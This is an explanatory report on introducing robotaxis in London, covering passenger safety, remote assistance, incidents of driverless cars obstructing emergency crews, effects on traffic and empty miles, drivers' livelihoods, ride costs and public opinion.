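A passenger who has fainted can't press a button to call for help. Cabin cameras could help, but one employee can't watch a hundred cars, so software would have to pick out the passengers who need checking. The software would make many mistakes, because a collapsed passenger looks a lot like a sleeping one.

The false alarms may be tolerable. As an invented example, suppose that in 10,000 rides one passenger collapses and 200 fall asleep, and that the software flags 95% of the collapses and 5% of the sleepers. It would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. At that rate, an employee could ask each flagged passenger through the speaker whether they were all right, and call 999 if nobody answered.

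The employee would then have to stop the car where paramedics could reach it, unless the 999 call handler advised going straight to a hospital. If nobody noticed that the passenger was unconscious, the car might drive them home as planned and wait there with them still inside.

### Coercion, and who may look inside

Coercion is much harder to detect. A teenager sent across London by a gang may sit quietly for the whole ride, and so may a woman travelling with a violent partner. Drivers often miss this too, though they sometimes overhear a threat. An abuser who booked the ride might also be able to change the destination from his phone, and the passenger would have no driver to ask for help.

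Continuous video and sound from every ride would give staff a better chance of noticing when a passenger needs help, but few passengers would want a stranger listening to them. According to Open Council Network's summary of the committee's June hearing, experts worried about the opposite danger, that driverless cars would become private spaces where nobody protects the passenger. A company could use software to monitor the cabin and show the video to staff only after an alarm. This would work reasonably well if a passenger collapsed, but badly if a frightened passenger looked calm.

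Removing the driver also removes a potential attacker. This could benefit some passengers substantially, and it is fair to weigh that against the loss of a witness.

The committee "did not hear convincing proposals" to safeguard passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. It wants TfL's guidance to require clear plans for passenger safety. Some companies may have better procedures than they described to the committee, particularly Waymo, which has carried passengers without drivers for years. But TfL would need to see those procedures before it could reasonably consent to them.

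### What remote staff can do

In remote assistance, unlike remote driving, the software keeps control of the car. Waymo's remote staff respond to queries sent by the software, such as whether a road is closed. Remote driving is riskier because video reaches the driver with a delay, so the car is always further along than it appears, and because the connection could fail. Waymo's passengers can contact support staff from inside the car.

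Wayve and Uber don't appear to have described the remote assistance they would use in London. Their supervised rides don't need it, because the safety operator can deal with a confusing junction or a sick passenger. Even a good year of supervised rides would therefore provide almost no evidence of how quickly remote staff answer or how many cars each can look after. Wayve could test this before removing the operators by telling some of them to leave ordinary problems to the remote team and step in only if there is danger.

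### Empty cars and emergency crews in the United States

In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded that their makers find a solution, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026). Cars had blocked ambulances and fire engines and entered active emergency scenes, according to the OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026).

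In one of the best-known cases, a Waymo blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. According to heise online's *After gunshots in entertainment district*, a video shows the car standing across a street and the ambulance backing up and taking another route before a police officer gets into the car. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self driving cars in emergencies*, from Witherite Law, says the video shows the car inching forward without doing so, and the officer apparently talking to the company through its external speaker. The head of the ambulance service said crews were on the scene within 57 seconds, so the blockage doesn't seem to have left the victims without help.

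City officials later said as many as five Waymos had blocked crews that night, and Waymo declined to attend a city safety meeting about it, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. Vehicles running the same software can make the same mistake at the same time, leaving remote staff with several urgent calls at once.

In Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. Body camera video shows a deputy constable having to drive it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). The car was in the way for more than three minutes, partly because a remote dispatcher asked for the officer's identification (OECD, 2026, *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion*). Checking identification helps prevent theft by people posing as officers, but three minutes is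 far too long at a fire, and a code agreed with the emergency services in advance would be quicker.

The officers in both cities could move the cars because they had steering wheels and pedals. Wayve's Fords have them too.

The Waymo that tried to get around California patrol cars in November did less harm, but the incident shows how a car can misread an instruction that people understand. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car edged towards a gap near the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line only after the officers closed the gap.

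None of these reports gives a rate for such incidents, and human drivers also get in the way of ambulances, but they will usually respond to a shout or a wave. Wayve's network could learn to obey an officer's hand signals from recordings of drivers obeying them, but these are rare in ordinary driving. London's supervised cars will encounter many sirens and a few cordons. If Wayve recorded whether the software or the operator responded first each time, it would have useful evidence of how the software handles emergencies before removing any operators from the cars.

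### The London incident: a police cordon in Harlesden

No published report appears to describe a self-driving car obstructing an ambulance in London. The widely shared video of an ambulance was filmed in Austin. The most similar London case involved the police and a Waymo car unconnected to Uber and Wayve's service.

In April 2026 a Waymo test car drove through a police cordon in Harlesden, north-west London, where detectives were investigating the stabbing of two men. Officers spoke to a person inside the car, who then reversed away, according to the radio station LBC. The car broke the police tape and narrowly missed a police car. A human was driving it manually at the time, according to the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing* (2026).

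The mistake was therefore human, so the incident is not evidence that self-driving software ignores cordons. If anything, it shows why it helps to have someone in the car, because the officers could tell the driver to back out.

Wright notes that the committee heard evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services" and that its report calls for closer liaison between the companies and emergency crews. The government has begun some of this work. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament in April that officials regularly meet frontline officers and the national bodies for police, ambulance and fire chiefs to develop procedures for dealing with automated vehicles. When a company applies for a permit, the local traffic authority would consider any effect on hospital access routes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

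The procedures should set a time limit for moving a car out of the way, and the companies could practise meeting it now. On a closed road, a police officer could walk up to one of the Fords and time how long the remote team takes to clear the lane, with the safety operator told not to intervene.

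## Effects on traffic and public transport

Driverless taxis would probably add some traffic in London unless many of their passengers shared rides or gave up private cars. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles with nobody aboard. Minicabs with human drivers also often run without passengers, so the effect on traffic depends mostly on which journeys the robotaxis replace. The 15 cars TfL has approved are far too few to show that.

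### How an empty mile becomes extra traffic

Robotaxis drive empty between trips, they attract people who would have taken the bus, walked or cycled, and they can block a street when they hesitate. The first two effects multiply each other. If 40% of a fleet's miles are empty, only 60% carry a passenger, so 100 miles of rides take 100 ÷ 0.6 = 167 miles of driving. The number of extra miles depends on what the passengers would have done otherwise:

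| Without robotaxis, the passengers would have | Vehicle miles then | Vehicle miles with robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken minicabs that are empty for 40% of their miles | 167 | 167 | 0 |
| Taken minicabs that are empty for 33% of their miles | 149 | 167 | +18 |
| Driven their own cars | 100 | 167 | +67 |
| Taken a bus or train that runs anyway, walked, cycled or stayed at home | 0 | 167 | +167 |

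As an invented example, suppose 50 of the 100 miles replace travel in minicabs that run empty as often as the robotaxis do, 20 replace travel in private cars, and 30 replace bus travel, walking and cycling. Traffic then grows by about 63 miles, 50 of them due to the switch from buses, walking and cycling.

### How often the cars run empty

Waymo has to report three kinds of mileage to California's regulator: miles driven while waiting for a request or moving into position, on the way to a passenger, and with a passenger aboard. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), Abdelhalim analysed the reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips. The cars had a passenger for 53.6% of those miles. That share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025.

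The distance driven without a passenger fell from 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8, probably because a larger fleet is more likely to have a car near the next passenger. The share of miles driven while waiting for a request showed no clear trend.

Some of the improvement has since disappeared. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the regulator's latest data to report that the share of miles driven empty rose from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9% in the third. At that rate, cars drive 192 miles for every 100 miles they carry passengers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that a pause in freeway driving may have left them badly spread out. The data can't show which explanation is right.

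Human drivers don't do much better. Abdelhalim cites 2019 research that put the empty share for services like Uber and Lyft above 40%. *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (Kuntzman, 2026) describes a study by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans. The researchers found that such services in New York drive 0.49 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, or 33% of the total. They put Waymo's California figure at 0.71, or 42%. Each mile with a passenger therefore takes 1.71 miles of driving in a Waymo in California, 14.8% more than the 1.49 in a New York Uber.

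One estimate is that 2,000 robotaxis in New York would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if every ride were new. If the rides replaced Uber and Lyft trips instead, the same ratio implies an increase of about 38,000 miles a day.

A study of New York concluded that replacing the city's hire cars with robotaxis would add traffic. The researchers withdrew the first version after Waymo found serious flaws in its safety analysis, and the revised version was much more favourable to robotaxis on crashes, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* confirms that the revised version kept the conclusion about traffic.

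Arielle Fleisher, a policy researcher at Waymo, objects that the study compares California with a much denser city. Where demand is dense, a car doesn't have to go far to reach its next passenger (Fleisher (2026), in *Waymo Speaks*). This objection is fair, and suggests that robotaxis could run empty less in central London than in California. But density also helps human drivers, so we can't infer from it whether robotaxis or human-driven cars would run empty more in the same city.

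Starting from depots puts robotaxis at a lasting disadvantage. Abdelhalim told Smith (2026), in *Why, Robot*, that companies have to spread their cars across the city from depots, whereas human drivers start from homes that are already spread out. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), a paper on managing electric fleets, reports that Waymo's San Francisco fleet has relied mainly on a single depot in the south-east of its service area. The cars also have to return to charge. Several small depots around London would shorten these trips, though land for them would be expensive.

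### Parking or circling between rides

A robotaxi that can park between trips adds no miles while it waits. In California, robotaxis spend about 58% of their empty time parked. The Hunter College researchers estimated that each 1% cut in parked time would add 1.5% to empty miles.

Waymo paid for a study of the same problem by academics in California and South Korea. They used Waymo's data to simulate about 1,700 cars in San Francisco, with and without permission to wait at the kerb between rides. Without permission to wait, the fleet's total distance rose by nearly 60%, or more than 200,000 km a day, according to Autofleet, whose simulator they used. Fleisher describes the same result as a cut of more than 60% in empty miles when the cars may wait. Together, these figures imply that the cars were still empty for roughly 40% of their miles when they could wait at the kerb.

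In the reply *Op-Ed*, San Francisco transport campaigner Kucera (2026) points out that the city doesn't ban kerb waiting, so the study compares present practice with a hypothetical ban. Kucera would let robotaxis wait but charge for the space, and expects a modest fee to cost operators less than driving around empty.

Fleisher argues that Waymo has a strong incentive to avoid empty miles because it pays for them, while Uber leaves its drivers to pay for theirs. Uber would have the same incentive in London if it owned Wayve's cars, but that might not stop empty cars from circling in the centre. If an empty mile costs 30p in electricity, tyres and wear, a car circling at 8 mph costs £2.40 an hour to run, which is less than the hourly charge at many central parking bays. Uber's costs also wouldn't include the time lost by passengers on buses stuck behind the car.

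### When a hesitant car blocks the street

Jeff Tumlin told the Transport Committee that hesitant robotaxis had added to congestion in San Francisco, which is a good place to look for such an effect because it has so many of them. Robotaxis made 3,576 trips there in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024, according to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from SFCTA, the county's transport authority. By 2025 Waymo had about a quarter of the city's ride-hailing trips, according to unofficial estimates in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026). Tumlin's evidence shows that blocked streets are a real problem for a transport authority, but not how much of San Francisco's congestion they cause. Wolmar's account of his evidence gives no measurement of the extra delay, and the city's traffic was also recovering from the pandemic during part of this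 period.

Doubling the time a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane can quadruple the total delay to vehicles behind it. Suppose a single lane carries one vehicle every six seconds, and a robotaxi blocks it for a minute. Ten vehicles queue behind it. If they then leave at one every two seconds while others keep arriving, the queue takes another 30 seconds to clear, and the total delay to drivers is about seven and a half minutes. A two-minute stop causes a total delay of 30 minutes, because twice as many vehicles queue and the queue lasts twice as long. If one of the vehicles is a bus with 60 people aboard, the total delay to people is far greater.

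Wayve's safety operators can end such a stop by taking over, so a supervised service causes less delay than the same software would without an operator, unless the operators wait to see whether the car resolves the problem.

### How the cars could reduce traffic

Robotaxis could reduce traffic if they persuaded people to sell their cars. A household without a car usually thinks harder about each trip, and may walk or take the bus more. Suppose a family drives 5,000 miles a year, sells its car and makes 2,000 of those miles by robotaxi. If robotaxis run empty for 40% of their miles, they drive 3,333 miles to serve the family, so traffic falls by a third. If the family makes 3,000 miles by robotaxi, the robotaxis drive 5,000 miles and traffic stays the same. At that empty share, selling the car reduces traffic only if the family travels less than 60% of its former mileage by robotaxi.

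Shared rides could help more, because two strangers going the same way need only one car. But Abdelhalim sees little sign so far that people want to share, because Waymo's trips in California averaged about 1.4 passengers throughout the study. Most of the additional passengers were probably travelling with family or friends.

Small shuttles that passengers expect to share look more promising. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) modelled them in two parts of Atlanta and found that automation could cut the distance they travel, both in total and while empty, especially in larger fleets. This result comes from a model, and people might be less willing to share a small vehicle when there is no driver.

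Robotaxi trips to stations can also cut driving a lot. If someone replaces a 12-mile drive with a two-mile robotaxi ride and a train, the robotaxi drives about 3.3 miles in total instead of the 12. But if the same person used to take a bus to the station, those 3.3 miles are extra traffic. Waymo has tried to encourage trips to stations with its "Transit Rewards" scheme. Public transport campaigners thought it might help regional rail but could not replace good buses, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Autonomous Vehicles* page.

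### What this means for the Mayor's targets

Motor vehicles drive roughly 20 billion miles a year in London, or about 55 million a day. The Mayor's target of cutting traffic by 10 to 15% therefore means removing 5.5 to 8 million miles a day.

At 150 miles each, 15 robotaxis drive 2,250 miles a day, or 0.004% of London's traffic. A thousand would account for 0.3%. If Uber had one robotaxi for each of its 45,000 London drivers, and all the robotaxis' driving were extra, the fleet would add 12% to the city's traffic and cancel out most or all of the planned cut in traffic. Much of that driving would replace existing minicab rides, so 12% is an upper limit for a fleet of that size.

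Robotaxis would have even less effect on the Mayor's other target, for 80% of trips to be made on foot, by cycle or by public transport. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026. At 1.4 passengers per ride, the same number of rides in London would make up about 71,000 of the roughly 26 million personal trips made there each day. Even if every passenger had previously walked, cycled or used public transport, the share of trips made in those ways would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points.

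Citywide averages would understate the problem on the busiest streets. Ableman expects companies to favour those streets, and a little extra traffic on a full road can cause much more delay. According to the Mayor's strategy, 75% of congestion comes from too much demand for limited street space, and better traffic management alone can't solve it (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Road space, driving and congestion*, 2025). Software that drives smoothly would therefore not help much if it also put more cars on the road.

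### Oslo's public transport model

Ableman recommended the model used in Ruter's Oslo trials, which send self-driving vehicles to areas with poor public transport. According to Jaffer, Ableman argued that these areas have less congestion for the vehicles to worsen.

Suburbs have fewer passengers, so by Fleisher's argument a car would have to drive further between pick-ups and would run empty more often. The extra driving may be worthwhile, because an empty mile on a quiet suburban road delays hardly anyone and a reliable link to the train could persuade a family to sell a car. Ruter's vehicles would still need enough passengers to justify the cost, and Jaffer's reports of Ableman's evidence give no ridership or traffic figures.

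Caroline Russell, the committee's chair, likes a version of the idea that uses minibuses. Jaffer reports in *Self-Driving Taxis could be “huge” opportunity for London transport* that Russell took a 15-minute ride in a Wayve car in June and called it "very smooth, really quite dull", but said congestion was the biggest question for TfL. She sees the biggest opportunity in the parts of outer London where people feel forced to own a car.

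In December 2026 the London Assembly requested research into such a model, though the request doesn't oblige the Mayor or TfL to act. The research would be most useful if it compared a shuttle contract with spending the same money on more frequent ordinary buses, which can also bring people to a station.

### What data could settle the question, and why a cap might help

Fifteen cars can't measurably change London's traffic. The share of their driving done without passengers would also be a poor guide to a larger fleet's, because a few cars serving nearly the whole city tend to be far from their next passenger. They also have to change operators between shifts, which driverless cars would not.

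The effects would be easier to measure if a few hundred cars operated in one borough. Vehicles drive about 1.7 million miles a day in an average borough, so 300 cars would account for about 2.7% of that. TfL could compare bus speeds there with those in similar boroughs, before and after the cars arrived, over several months. It would also need to ask passengers how they would have travelled otherwise, because mileage records can't show that.

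Wright reported that the committee wants TfL to make companies monitor empty miles and share their data. California publishes only monthly totals for most of Waymo's driving and lets the company redact much of the rest, so outsiders can't tell whether the empty miles are driven on crowded streets. TfL should therefore ask for mileage by area and hour, time spent parked, and the location and duration of every stop that blocks traffic.

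The supply of drivers limits the number of cars today. A fleet cap would replace that limit and contain the damage while TfL collected this evidence. Refusing the next 500 cars is also much easier than withdrawing 500 that passengers already rely on. Kucera calls limiting the number of cars the obvious way to cut their mileage, but San Francisco has no power to do it.

A cap is crude because it restricts a car taking people to stations in Havering as much as one circling Soho. It could also raise the share of miles driven empty, since a small fleet has to drive further to reach each passenger. Open Plans suggests considering fees instead, and a charge for each empty mile on busy streets would target the problem more directly. If London chose a cap, it could set separate limits for the centre and the suburbs, and raise them as companies showed that buses were not slowing down.

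## Drivers' livelihoods and the cost of a ride

The dozen Wayve cars on the Uber app take almost no work from London's drivers, and they can't make rides cheaper while each car carries a paid operator. Both could change once the cars run without operators. More than 100,000 people hold licences to drive minicabs in London, and their unions want a funded transition plan, and a say in it, before that happens. Ministers reply with a forecast of 38,000 new jobs by 2035, but it doesn't subtract any lost driving jobs.

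### How many people drive for hire

Mayor Sadiq Khan told the London Assembly that London has 120,000 private hire drivers, according to TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised*. City AM's *Robotaxis are coming* gives a figure of more than 100,000. These are counts of licences, and some holders drive only occasionally. The London Assembly (2026) puts the national total at more than 380,000 licensed drivers. About a third of the country's taxi and private hire drivers are in London, according to a committee submission from the Greater London Authority. A third of the national total is about 127,000, which is consistent with Khan's figure once black cab drivers are added to it.

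It is less clear how many of them depend on Uber. Kersley puts the number of drivers on Uber's London app at 45,000, but City AM gives the same number for those who drove regularly for Uber before 2022, so the figure may be several years old.

In June, delegates at the annual congress of the GMB, a general union with many private hire members, heard that robotaxis put more than 300,000 jobs at risk (Morning Star, *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer*, 2026). That is roughly the number of private hire drivers in the country, so it is a measure of how many people are exposed rather than a forecast of job losses.

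### What drivers stand to lose

The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) says in *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) that drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. The union gives no figures for drivers' earnings or what they owe on their cars. But its argument doesn't depend on exact figures, because a driver's costs are mostly fixed. In an invented example, a driver takes £900 a week after Uber's commission and spends £400 of it on car finance, insurance and charging. If robotaxis take a tenth of the trips, takings fall to £810, but most of the costs stay the same. The driver's income falls by about 18%, from £500 to about £410.

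A driver in this position would probably never receive a dismissal letter, because the app can offer them fewer trips instead. Uber's drivers are legally "workers", which entitles them to the minimum wage and holiday pay but not to redundancy pay. TaxiPoint reported that Clive Efford, a Labour MP, has compared their situation to that of the staff P&O Ferries sacked without notice in 2022. The comparison conveys how excluded the drivers feel, but a slow loss of trips would be harder to see than a mass sacking, and harder to challenge in court.

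Most black cab drivers spend years learning London's streets for the exam known as the Knowledge, which is of little use in any other job. In June 2025 they didn't seem very worried about robotaxis. Steve McNamara, who leads the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, called robotaxis in London a "fantasy", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Private hire drivers have protested more. IWGB members repeatedly interrupted a Transport Committee hearing until security officers removed them, TaxiPoint reported. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) declared a "state of emergency" over the work of 100,000 app drivers, according to the Morning Star. The union then urged TfL to step in when Uber opened its interest list, according to *ADCU accuses TfL of abandoning drivers* (2026) in the trade magazine PHTM.

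### What the unions want

The unions disagree about whether the cars should come at all. IWGB wants Khan and TfL to stop them, and says New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has done so there. Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials* reports that ADCU asked Andy Burnham, then preparing to become prime minister, to pause the rollout. *Stop the robotaxi rollout for good*, a campaign on the petition site Organise, calls for no new permits until TfL publishes a safety and employment framework written with licensed drivers.

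The GMB union's congress voted for a fund for workers who lose their jobs to automated vehicles, paid for by a levy on the companies that run the vehicles. The union also wants a legal right to consultation when an employer moves tasks from people to machines. Ali Haydor, a private hire driver and delegate, said workers should not "carry all the risks while companies take all the rewards".

The levy would do more for London's drivers than the consultation right. If Waymo took passengers from Uber's drivers, it would not have to consult them, because it doesn't employ them, but it would still have to pay the levy. The right would also need careful drafting to cover Uber, which would be sending passengers to a different car rather than automating a job in the usual sense.

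### The companies' reply and the 38,000 jobs

Uber's managers say human drivers will not be fully replaced any time soon, according to the trade magazine PHTM. The Independent's *London black cab drivers react to news robotaxis are set to launch* quotes a Waymo spokesman who said "We're not here to replace anyone" and described the cars as another option for passengers.

Uber's claim is almost certainly true. If a driverless car completes 24 trips a day and a full-time driver completes 84 a week, each car does the work of two drivers. Replacing 45,000 full-time drivers would then take 22,500 cars, 1,500 times as many as TfL has approved. But drivers can lose a lot of income long before robotaxis replace them all. In the mixed fleet that Uber plans, robotaxis would presumably take the steady trade and leave people to cover the peaks, and few drivers could pay for a car by working only Friday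 and Saturday nights.

Waymo's reply holds only if most of its passengers would otherwise have stayed at home or travelled other than by taxi. In that case drivers would lose little, but the cars would add more traffic.

Ministers point to new work elsewhere. When the DfT brought the driverless pilots forward in June 2025, it promised "38,000 jobs on the horizon" in a press release listed by the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government's self-driving policy unit. SiliconANGLE reported that the DfT also expected the industry to add £42 billion to the economy by 2035.

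Both figures match a forecast several years old by a government-backed innovation centre, which techUK has also cited to Parliament. Connected Places Catapult's *Market Summary for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* predicts 23,400 jobs in making self-driving technology in 2035 and another 14,600 in its supply chain, which add up to 38,000. The researchers worked this out in several steps:

1. They forecast sales of vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 of automation, in Britain and abroad.
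2. They estimated how much of the technology British firms would make, from Britain's past trade in similar products.
3. They converted that output into jobs, using the amount of labour each industry normally needs.
4. They added supply-chain jobs with standard multipliers.

The result depends heavily on the first two steps. The low scenario has 8,000 direct technology jobs and the high one has 53,800. The forecast also assumes that software will make up a growing share of the technology's value, which helps Britain because it would import most of the sensors. If software's share stayed at 35%, there would be about a quarter fewer jobs.

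Robotaxis account for a small part of the forecast of 38,000 jobs. The forecast covers cars, vans, lorries and buses, including privately owned cars. A British firm could sell a lot of software to carmakers, as Wayve plans to, even if no robotaxis operated in London. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that London would gain jobs by allowing them.

The Catapult's researchers expected 49,000 jobs in building the vehicles, but left them out of the forecast gain of 38,000 because those jobs would displace others in building ordinary cars. They did not subtract lost driving jobs, and they say they left out any fall in demand for "conventional taxi services". If robotaxis displaced one in ten of the country's 380,000 licensed drivers, the loss would equal the whole gain. The forecast also omits possible benefits, such as better road safety and the value of travellers' time, so it can't show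 whether the country would be better off overall.

The £42 billion is an even worse measure of what the economy would gain. In the Catapult's forecast, £41.7 billion is the total value of self-driving vehicles sold in Britain in 2035, including imports and the value of the cars themselves as well as their self-driving technology. The Catapult expects the technology to contribute £2.7 billion directly to the economy and building the vehicles to contribute £6.3 billion, though much of that manufacturing would replace existing car production.

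### What a ride costs with an operator and without one

If a safety operator costs £20 an hour and the car completes two trips an hour, the operator adds £10 to the cost of each trip. These figures are illustrative, as neither Uber nor Wayve appears to have published its own. An ordinary minicab driver earning the same would also add £10, so a supervised ride saves nothing on labour and costs more once the sensors and software are included. Passengers pay the usual fare, so someone other than the passenger must cover the extra cost.

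The gap may be wider in quiet hours. Uber pays ordinary drivers by the trip, so they bear much of the cost of waiting. If Wayve pays its operators by the hour, an operator whose car gets only one trip in an hour costs £20 for that trip.

The sensors add little to the cost of a ride. Wayve says those on its test Fords cost no more than $2,000, or about £1,500. Spread over four years at 24 trips a day, that is about 4p a trip. On the same basis, the estimated $30,000 cost of converting one of Waymo's Jaguars comes to about 64p a trip. The larger unknowns are the costs of software, insurance, and the people who clean and charge the cars.

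If Uber owns the Wayve cars, it has to pay for them even when nobody wants a ride, a cost it normally leaves to its drivers.

A driverless service replaces the operator with remote assistants, who each look after several cars. If an assistant also costs £20 an hour, the labour cost per trip is £10 divided by the number of cars per assistant. The table adds a low and a high guess for the other costs that a driverless service has and an ordinary minicab doesn't, and leaves out costs that both have, such as electricity. The driverless service is cheaper if its total is below the minicab driver's £10 a trip.

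| Cars per assistant | Assistant's cost per trip | Total if other extra costs are £4 | Total if other extra costs are £8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.00 | £14.00 | £18.00 |
| 2 | £5.00 | £9.00 | £13.00 |
| 5 | £2.00 | £6.00 | £10.00 |
| 10 | £1.00 | £5.00 | £9.00 |
| 20 | £0.50 | £4.50 | £8.50 |
| 50 | £0.20 | £4.20 | £8.20 |

If other costs are £4, a driverless ride is cheaper once each assistant looks after two cars. If they are £8, each assistant has to look after six. If they reach £10, the ride is not cheaper however many cars each assistant looks after.

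Once each remote assistant oversees ten cars, adding more cars per assistant saves at most another £1 a trip. Raising the number from ten to 50 saves 80p a trip but risks leaving passengers and ambulance crews waiting when several cars get into trouble at once, as reportedly happened in Austin. TfL could therefore require a well-staffed remote team without making the service much more expensive.

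### Prices and earnings where the cars are already driverless

A company can save money by removing the driver without charging passengers less. In spring 2025 Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that a Waymo in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, against less than $16 for an Uber. By the end of the year the Waymo still cost about $20, but the average Uber had risen to about $17.50. These prices leave out tips, and a 13% tip would bring the later Uber price to about the same as Waymo's. They are also a year old, and a company with too few cars to meet demand has little reason to lower its fares.

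Competition among Uber, Waymo and Freenow would be the most likely cause of lower fares in London. If Uber faced little competition, it could charge the usual fare and keep the savings. Passengers would then gain little, and drivers would still lose trips. If fares fell, human drivers on the same app would probably earn less per trip.

The effect on drivers' earnings is harder to measure. A fairly small fleet can take a large share of a city's ride-hailing trips. Waymo has an estimated quarter of San Francisco's with only about 1,000 cars, according to its spokesman. Human drivers there lost 25% of their work if they would otherwise have driven all of Waymo's trips, but about 14% if half of those trips would not otherwise have been ride-hailing trips.

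Average earnings might not show a loss of either size. If a quarter of drivers quit, the rest could be as busy as before, with no drop in hourly pay. A useful study would follow the same drivers for several years, including those who quit, and compare them with drivers in a similar city without robotaxis. San Francisco is also hard to compare with London because its market is much smaller and its drivers have different legal rights.

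### Plans for a fair transition, and TfL's answer

The London Assembly Transport Committee concluded in October that TfL should seek a fair transition for the private hire trade and funding for it. The committee wants planning for possible job losses to include retraining and redeployment, EconoTimes reported. GMB London welcomed this in *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'* and asked TfL and the DfT to begin this work before driverless services start. In the same statement, Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, said London should not be afraid to refuse driverless cars.

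As of early December, TfL does not appear to have published a formal reply, and it has not said whether its guidance for permit applicants will cover jobs. TaxiPoint reported that Baker had asked Khan to add the question to the work of his AI and Jobs Taskforce, an independent group chaired by Martha Lane-Fox. Khan has since referred it to the group. "We cannot pretend it is not happening," he told the Assembly. He also mentioned a £12 million package of free AI training for small businesses, which would be of little use to most minicab drivers.

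Only some of them could move to other jobs in the industry. Drivers could become safety operators, as those in Wayve's cars have, but those jobs are meant to be phased out. They could also become remote assistants, but rides are cheaper when each assistant covers more cars, which leaves fewer of these jobs. With ten cars to an assistant, one hour of remote work replaces ten hours of driving. Cleaning and charging the cars would provide more work, though perhaps not at the same pay.

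Drivers who lose their work would need money for retraining early. In an invented example, 1,000 driverless cars each make 24 trips a day and together displace 2,000 full-time drivers. A levy of 50p a trip would raise about £4.4 million a year. Retraining the drivers at £5,000 each would cost £10 million, which the levy would take more than two years to raise. A driver with car payments due can't wait that long, so the government would have to advance the money or start collecting the levy while the fleets were small. Only Parliament could impose such a levy, which is presumably why GMB addressed its demand to the government.

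Adding robotaxis more slowly might protect more drivers than retraining. About 6,000 drivers would leave each year if 5% of London's 120,000 private hire drivers retire or move on. If each robotaxi does the work of two drivers, as assumed above, the city could add 3,000 a year without taking trips from the drivers who stay, provided that new drivers didn't replace those who left. Khan gave drivers' livelihoods as one of his reasons for suggesting a cap on the number of robotaxis.

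## How Londoners and reporters received the service

By launch day more than 140,000 people had opted in to Wayve's cars on the Uber app, yet in a June survey 42% of Londoners opposed such cars and only 29% supported them. The two findings are compatible because the sign-ups amount to about 2% of London's adults, and the survey implies that far more people than that would use the cars. Reporters who rode in them mostly found the driving smooth, though operators took over on at least two of the press rides around the launch. Very few accounts from paying passengers have appeared since.

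### Sign-ups and survey answers

Uber's interest list opened in June and had passed 100,000 names by early August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Wayve and Uber advance autonomous ride services in London*.

Joining is free, takes a few taps in the Uber app and doesn't commit anyone to a ride. People may have joined out of enthusiasm or curiosity. The total excludes people who saw the button and ignored it.

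YouGov surveyed 1,053 London adults online between 12 and 19 June and weighted the answers to represent all adults in the city. The London Assembly's Transport Committee commissioned the survey, according to the Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026). The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) contains the full results. 7% of respondents strongly supported the cars and 23% strongly opposed them. Another 23% had no view either way, and 6% didn't know.

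| | Uber's list | YouGov's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Uber customers who chose to join | A weighted sample of London adults |
| What they did | Asked for better odds of a ride | Said whether they supported the cars "in principle" and would use them |
| Who would be in the driving seat | A safety operator, at least at first | The question didn't mention an operator |
| Result | More than 140,000 sign-ups | 42% opposed, 29% in favour, 29% likely to use the cars |

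London has about seven million adults. If 29% of them are likely to use the cars, that is about two million people, and the 7% who said "very likely" are about 490,000. The survey suggests much more interest than the list does. Even if everyone on the list was in the "very likely" group, more than two-thirds of that group had not signed up, perhaps because they don't use Uber or hadn't heard of the list.

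Opponents led supporters by 13 points, more than sampling error can explain. For a sample of this size, the margin of error on that gap is about five points either way, or a little more after weighting.

The survey's wording matters more, because YouGov described "driverless taxis or robotaxis", and someone who pictured an empty front seat could oppose that and still accept a ride with an operator. If many people did, the survey understates support for the present service. The sign-ups would be an equally misleading measure of interest in the driverless service the companies want to run later, because Uber was already telling people in June that a safety operator would be on board at first.

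People can want to ride in a driverless taxi and still distrust the technology. The Harris Poll UK's *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* reported that 40% of British adults polled in January 2026 said they would consider taking a fully driverless taxi in a city. People were consistently more willing to try one than they were comfortable with it.

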